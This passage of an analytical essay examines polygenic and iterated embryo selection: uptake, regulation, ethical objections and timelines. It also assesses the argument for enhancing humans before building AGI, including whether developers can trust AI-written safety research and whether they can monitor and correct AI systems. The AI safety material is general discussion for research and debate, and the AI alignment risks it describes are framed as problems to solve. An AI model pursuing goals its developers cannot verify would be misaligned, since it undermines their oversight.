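The number of users is much harder to establish. BioEdge's *Nature sceptical of polygenic embryo tests* (2025) cites the journal *Nature*'s figure of only a few hundred users in the United States. That figure covers screening for disease and probably predates the public sale of IQ predictions, so it is a poor guide to current use. Even ten times that number would be well below the 9,000 American births a year in the paper's lowest scenario.

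Most countries' rules distinguish between medical and non-medical selection, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute. American companies face few restrictions. Singapore does not permit polygenic embryo screening, according to *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, which also cites evidence that clinics in China have used it. Bostrom's guess that Singapore might promote selection has therefore not come true so far.

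Professional bodies advise against polygenic screening. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has said that the practice "has moved too fast with too little evidence", and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine reached a similar view in 2025. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes it as still experimental. Scientists are divided, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026).

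### The forecasts so far

In 2014 Bostrom allowed five to ten years for researchers to gather enough data for effective selection among IVF embryos, ten years for substantial uptake, and 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up and start work. This adds up to 35 to 45 years, so he expected no significant effect on society before the middle of the century.

The scientific part of the forecast was about right. Polygenic scores good enough for a modest gain existed by 2019, and Herasight was selling IQ predictions by 2025. Choosing among five embryos with the best current scores would produce a larger gain than choosing between two with a perfect predictor, at least before accounting for losses in IVF.

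Uptake looks more likely to fall behind the paper's timeline. Ten years of growth after the first stage would end between 2029 and 2034. IVF accounts for only a few percent of American births, so use could not reach 10% even if every IVF patient chose selection. Reaching 10% would require many fertile couples to choose IVF, or laboratory-made eggs that spared women the injections and surgery.

For now, events match the top left of the scenario table, where the public argument matters more than the direct effects. The paper's forecast of "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects runs to 2064. A child born in 2026 will be 38 by then, which leaves time for one selected generation to enter the professions but hardly for a second.

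### Ethical objections and replies

The best-known objection to embryo selection is that it is eugenics. The science writer Philip Ball makes this objection in the title of *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’* (2026), where he calls the sale of embryo selection sinister. Defenders usually answer that the old eugenics was wrong because states coerced people, whereas parents now choose for themselves.

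Robert Sparrow attacks this answer in *A not so new eugenics*. The philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu judge enhancement by its consequences but also defend people's right to refuse it, and Sparrow argues that these commitments conflict. If the best consequences are what matters, there is a case for pressing reluctant parents to select, and the distance from the old eugenics is "not that large". A defender can avoid this conclusion by treating reproductive freedom as a limit on the pursuit of good consequences, but must then accept that many parents will choose "worse" embryos.

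Bostrom described a case that the appeal to free choice would not cover, in which a government might pay citizens outside the ruling clan to select embryos for docility and obedience.

Some people object to raising human intelligence at all. Bostrom answers them with the reversal test, which he devised with the philosopher Toby Ord. By this test, anyone who thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is the best one or else suspect that they are biased towards the status quo.

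A second version of the test starts with a toxic spill that threatens to lower everyone's intelligence. Most people would accept a treatment that cancels the damage. If the poison later fades, the treatment will leave everyone smarter than before the spill. Anyone who would not then reverse the treatment's effect has a reason to favour raising intelligence without a spill.

Bostrom lists several possible responses, including the risks, the costs of transition and the possibility that evolution has already found a good balance. Another response is that the treatment in the story benefits people who already exist, while choosing a different embryo produces a different child, so no child becomes smarter than he or she would have been. The test also leaves open who would get the benefits.

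D'Agostino's *Optimized Offspring* (2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Polygenic scores are also less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, which would widen the gap. Live Science's *Emerging embryo selection technologies are currently little more than snake oil* gives Pacific Islander Americans as an example of a group that would largely miss the health benefits. Public funding could cover the price, as it does for other medical care, but making the scores more accurate for these groups would require large genetic studies of them.

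The inequality objection is strongest in the 10% adoption scenario. At 0.25% adoption, any test now available would have only a tiny effect on society, and at 90% most families would benefit.

Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, raises a separate worry about competition between parents, arguing that companies such as Herasight push them to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Bostrom used much the same pressure to explain how selection might spread, with reluctant parents joining in so that their children were not at a disadvantage. Defenders can reply that parents already buy tutoring and school places for this reason, and that intelligence, unlike a place at Harvard, is useful even when everyone has more of it. *The Economist* endorsed screening in 2026 mainly because parents want to give their children the best chance, according to a critical reply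 by Pelliccioni (2026), *Against Designer-ish Babies*.

Pelliccioni's article appeared on the website of Rehumanize International, which campaigns against abortion and the destruction of embryos. Better predictions do not remove the objection for people who believe that embryos have a right to life. Selecting among embryos that a couple has already made for IVF need not increase the number discarded, but the number would rise if fertile couples turned to IVF to select embryos.

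The bioethicist Daphne Martschenko and the sociologist Sam Trejo warn in Live Science (2026) that parents may demand more of a child they selected, and that people born without selection may be stigmatized as genetically inferior. These harms could occur even if the scores hardly worked, since they depend only on what people believe. Honest reporting of the small gains and wide uncertainty would help, but companies have an incentive to advertise the largest number they can.

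The stakes are more direct for disabled people. If IQ is normally distributed and everyone gained 4 points, the share of people with an IQ below 70 would fall from about 2.3% to 1.2%, although selection on common variants would miss many severe disabilities caused by a single mutation or an extra chromosome. Disabled World's *Embryonic Selection* links embryo selection to the question of what it means to value human diversity. Critics fear that screening out a condition expresses contempt for people who live with it, and that support for them will shrink as their numbers fall.

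Savulescu, who was also senior author on the 2026 study, wants rules to depend on how a trait affects a child's life, whether or not it counts as a disease. Such rules would allow selection against some non-medical traits and might forbid it for some mild medical ones. Someone would also have to decide whether a life goes worse because of the trait itself or because of how others treat people who have it.

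## The argument for enhancing people before building advanced AI

Shulman and Bostrom's published abstract describes intelligence as an influence on incomes and "a major input to scientific progress", but does not mention AI. In 2013 MIRI connected the paper to its main concern, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. MIRI wanted someone to build "Friendly AI", an AGI that reliably benefits people, before anyone built any other kind of AGI.

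MIRI thought IES might be the only kind of intelligence amplification, apart from running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, strong enough to change the odds of safe AI much. It could not tell whether IES would improve or worsen those odds. A smarter humanity might be wiser and more likely to make AI safe. But work on AGI is easier to divide among many researchers than work on Friendly AI, so a larger supply of clever people might speed up AGI more than Friendly AI.

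Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, gave arguments on both sides. Friendly AI might be so hard to build that only a team with IQs above 200 could do it, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unsafe AGI through a few more decades of trial and error. Smarter people might also notice the danger sooner. Shulman suggested to him that AI development would come to depend more on the designers' understanding and less on computing power.

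One objection is that powerful enhancement would spread widely and speed up economic growth and science in general. Muehlhauser gave this objection the most weight, and he leaned towards thinking a slower-growing world was safer. Giving the technology only to safety researchers would avoid the problem, but he expected it to be very hard to keep secret. He also doubted the benefits, because he thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if nobody was racing them, and he wasn't confident that rationality or philosophical skill keeps rising with IQ above about 140.

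Bostrom took the opposite view. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats biological enhancement as one of several paths to an intellect far beyond the human range. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary, the book suggests that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, and that most of the paths probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end.

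In an essay for The Conversation that year, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom granted that enhancement would lead machines to overtake people sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it better on balance for "a more competent breed of human" to oversee the change. An earlier date worried him less than it worried Muehlhauser because, as *Superintelligence* explains, most of the danger comes from a single transition and so depends more on how well prepared people are than on the year.

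Bostrom's general rule is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, shows that enhancement fits both categories, because it is a path to superintelligence and could also help people learn to control one.

The argument for enhancing people first has four premises:

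1. Human insight is what limits progress on making AGI safe.
2. Genetic enhancement could supply far more of it.
3. Enhanced people would advance safety more than they would speed up AGI.
4. They would arrive in time.

### Whether insight is the limit

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has made the most detailed recent version of the argument. He worked on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that are good for people, before turning to genetics with the Berkeley Genomics Project. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he argues that safe AGI probably requires solving philosophical problems that people alive now could not solve in the few decades available. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he compares the task to the Ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon in 15 years.

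The Greeks had much the same brains as the people who reached the Moon but lacked two thousand years of accumulated knowledge. The comparison therefore supports gaining more time at least as well as it supports raising intelligence. Muehlhauser's estimate of 50 to 150 years supports the same conclusion.

AI itself could also supply the insight, and Shulman's later public work deals with a world in which it does. The 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* is about what happens if AI can match top professionals using only the brain's 20 watts of power. A cent's worth of electricity could then produce research that now costs hundreds of dollars.

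If developers could trust such systems with safety research, human minds would no longer limit that research. That trust is hard to establish because, although a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, nobody has a similar check for a claim about what goals an AI will have once it is far more capable. Benson-Tilsen's premise is most plausible if judging AI-written safety research takes nearly as much insight as producing it.

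### How much enhancement it would take

Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He doesn't aim higher because changing how humans are made carries risks, and he considers going further an unnecessary risk.

Seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points, and he estimates that existing polygenic scores would allow about half that gain. He takes a score that explains a little over 12% of the variance in IQ and assumes that a laboratory raises it by ten standard deviations, which would raise IQ by at least 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. If the score's correlation with IQ were 0.45, as Herasight's is, the gain would be 68 points.

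A gain of 50 IQ points would still matter if enough people had it. With average parents, the children's mean IQ would be 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 now exceeds. Ten thousand such births would produce about 5,000 people above that level, roughly three times as many as a year of ordinary American births produces. One-step selection is far too weak to produce a gain this large, so the argument depends on IES or a method of similar strength.

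IQ may not be enough, as Muehlhauser warned. Benson-Tilsen agrees that wisdom, philosophical insight and persistence are probably harder to raise than intelligence. He answers that if enough people have the intelligence, some of them will have the other qualities by chance. If one in 100 did, the ten thousand births would yield 100 suitable people, though some of them would choose other careers.

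### Safety or speed

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancing people would help AI safety more than it would help AGI development. The title refers to human intelligence amplification and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. His main argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. A surgeon, for example, has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards, while anyone with a knife can injure a patient. People building AGI without regard to safety can also learn by trial and error, but those who need the first AGI to be safe may get only one attempt, so they have to rely on theory. Extra insight should therefore help safety work more.

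This argument is strongest if AI developers already have most of the ideas they need. Benson-Tilsen doubts that they do, which is one of his main reasons for thinking that AGI may be far off. But if missing ideas are holding AGI back, enhanced people could supply those ideas too. The longer missing ideas delay AGI, the more likely enhanced people are to arrive before it, but the more they could also do to speed it up.

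He also applies Bostrom's reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably help. Someone who thinks, like Muehlhauser, that slower progress is safer could reject the first premise on the grounds that a less intelligent population would build AGI later and with less danger.

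Smarter AI researchers might also understand the danger better, and reckless work would be harder to defend if clearly more able people opposed it. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to risk building AGI. Benson-Tilsen presumes this last effect is not very large, since many developers want money, power or status. He also accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves.

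One objection is that many smart people already choose to build AGI. He replies that changing this is a hard problem that itself needs more brainpower. That reply is too easy, because it would justify enhancement no matter how badly smart people behaved. The premise remains the least certain of the four while AI development continues, and no evidence from existing people comes close to settling it.

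### Whether they would arrive in time

The time needed can be added up from the present:

| Stage | Fast case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory eggs and sperm good enough for IES | 7 years | 20 years |
| Selection, at six months a round | 2.5 years (5 rounds) | 5 years (10 rounds) |
| Pregnancy | 0.75 years | 0.75 years |
| Growing up and training | 20 years | 25 years |
| Total | About 30 years | About 51 years |
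| First researchers start work | 2057 | 2077 |

The fast case starts from the Metaculus forecast of a first birth from laboratory gametes in 2033 and assumes, very optimistically, that IES could begin immediately. The researchers would then still have to solve the problem.

Growing up takes about two thirds of the time in the fast case, and better laboratory methods would not shorten it much. Benson-Tilsen thinks repeated selection on cells going through meiosis, without making embryos in between, could take only a few months. That would shorten the fast case by about two years.

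Many people expect AGI much sooner than this. Benson-Tilsen writes in his *FAQ* that a very common objection to his work is that AGI will probably come within a decade or two. If it came in 20 years, the oldest IES children would be nine, even in the fast case.

Even if AI is forecast to arrive much later, enhancement may not come first. In 2014 Bostrom cited a survey of AI researchers that gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, seven years before the fast case. If AGI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it had not arrived would be 21% after 30 years and 7% after 51 years. At 10% a year, the chances fall to 4% and 0.5%.

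### The case for starting anyway

Benson-Tilsen accepts much of the timing objection. He writes that reprogenetics, his term for using genetic technology to shape future children, is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. Judging by the table, the same seems true of IES if AGI comes within about 30 years.

He doesn't think anyone should be more than 80% confident that AGI will come within 15 years. He thinks today's AI has mostly copied its skills from human data and is still much worse than people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. He expects AI to speed up coding more than it speeds up the most important research. This case has weakened because AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that had long been open, and they could not have copied those solutions from people.

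His next point applies even if AGI will probably come soon. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation, or the third working on speeding up human intelligence amplification. When people choose the most important field without checking how many others have chosen it, they can leave a less important field almost empty.

Some funding is now available, but not much. In 2026 the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund held a grant round for human self-enhancement and empowerment and planned to give $2–4 million. Benson-Tilsen was one of its recommenders. The whole round would cover at most 4% of the $100 million that Branwen assumed for a shared IES programme.

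The numerical part of the reply concerns the value of getting a solution earlier. Suppose AGI has a constant chance *h* of arriving each year and causes extinction if it comes before people have a lasting solution. Moving that solution from year 50 to year 40 then lowers the risk by the chance that AGI would have arrived between those years:

reduction in risk = (1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

At 5% a year, this is 0.129 − 0.077, or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, it is about 1 point. Even one point would matter a great deal if it lowered the chance of human extinction.

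These figures assume that AGI is always fatal if built before the solution and never fatal if built afterwards, and that the work saves a full ten years. If AGI built before the solution were fatal only half the time, and the solution worked only half the time, the 5-point benefit would fall to 1.3 points. A project that brings the solution forward from year 41 to year 40 gains only about 0.6 points, even before these reductions. If enhanced people also sped up AGI, the benefit would be smaller still.

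Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI also understates the value for someone who expects AGI soon but may be badly wrong. If someone gives an 80% chance to AGI within 15 years and a 20% chance to a much slower course, in which AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the slower course alone makes the ten-year gain worth 1.6 points, on the same assumptions about the solution. Short forecasts therefore weaken Benson-Tilsen's case less than his 10% example suggests, but nearly all of its value comes from the possibility that those forecasts are wrong.

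### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it would probably take decades too. Geneticists can learn from differences among people who already exist, whereas someone testing a new brain treatment might wait a year for one result from one volunteer. Animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe but not whether it improves human reasoning. Adult brains have also lost much of their flexibility, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach.

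His optimistic upper estimate for editing genes in adult brain cells is a gain of two or three standard deviations in intelligence. He thinks implants that link distant parts of the brain would probably need more than a million connections to have a major effect. Existing implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and electrodes tend to kill neurons where they enter.

These are good reasons to doubt quick success, but they don't make the genetic route faster. An adult method that took 25 years to develop would still produce results sooner than IES would in its fast case. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave his current work to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, if one existed.

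### Enhancement during a halt to AI

A long halt to AI development would make timing much less of a problem and give enhanced people less opportunity to speed up AGI. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sees enhancement as a main way to avoid extinction once people have delayed AGI but cannot hold it back forever. He hopes much smarter people would use the extra time to solve alignment.

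Yudkowsky had also argued that economic growth increases the risk from AI, and Muehlhauser's pessimism about enhancement rested largely on that claim. The two positions are compatible because faster progress is dangerous when it shortens a race to AGI, but much less so when an enforced halt covers AGI and lets other research continue.

Benson-Tilsen questions the point of a pause if nobody uses it to develop a lasting solution. He compares this to bailing out a leaking boat without repairing the hull. If enhancement is the only long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

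That equivalence is correct, but on the timings above, governments would have to enforce the pause for 30 to 50 years, through many changes of leadership and while computers kept improving. A ten-year pause would end before the first birth from IES, even in the fast case. A short pause could still help other safety work, but it would need a different justification.

### Whether enhanced people would be safer than AI

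The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that greatly enhanced people would pose a harder alignment problem than AI does. Society would come to depend on their decisions, and humans are known to scheme, seek status and become worse when they gain power. Developers can edit an AI, retrain it, restore an earlier version, test thousands of copies and monitor at least part of its reasoning, but parents and governments can do none of this to a person.

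Genetic selection would give little control over character. Researchers would have to know how genetic variants affect fine details of personality in people far outside the present human range, and each experiment would take about 20 years. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, so success with one would not carry over to the rest the way it does when a company copies an AI.

Millidge rejects the idea that humans have special access to human values. He thinks people learn their moral ideals mainly from culture and language, which AI systems can also learn from. He also thinks enhancement would help only in a narrow set of circumstances, because neuroscience good enough to monitor and correct enhanced people would probably be good enough to build AGI or copy a brain into a computer.

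The best answer is that AI developers have better tools for correcting a mind than parents do, but they start with a much less familiar kind of mind. An enhanced child would have a human brain, with the attachments and social instincts that usually come with it, and would grow up among other people. Benson-Tilsen makes this point when he compares genetic methods with simulated brains. Genetic methods modify a normal human brain, while a simulation has to rebuild the brain from scratch and could distort its values in the process.

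Enhanced people who turned out badly would also be less dangerous than AIs that did, because people cannot copy themselves in seconds or grow brains larger than their skulls. Benson-Tilsen adds that widely available enhancement would help the majority restrain people who misuse their abilities. This protection would weaken if a small group controlled the technology, or if enhanced people became so capable that nobody else could judge what they were doing.

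Millidge's objection is therefore strongest against a huge, rapid programme. He calculates that at $100,000 a person, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million enhanced births, nearly three times the number of births in the United States. Branwen's cautious approach would raise intelligence in stages. If it were limited at first to a few thousand children, the rest of society would remain in charge, but each wait between stages would add 20 years or more to the timetable.
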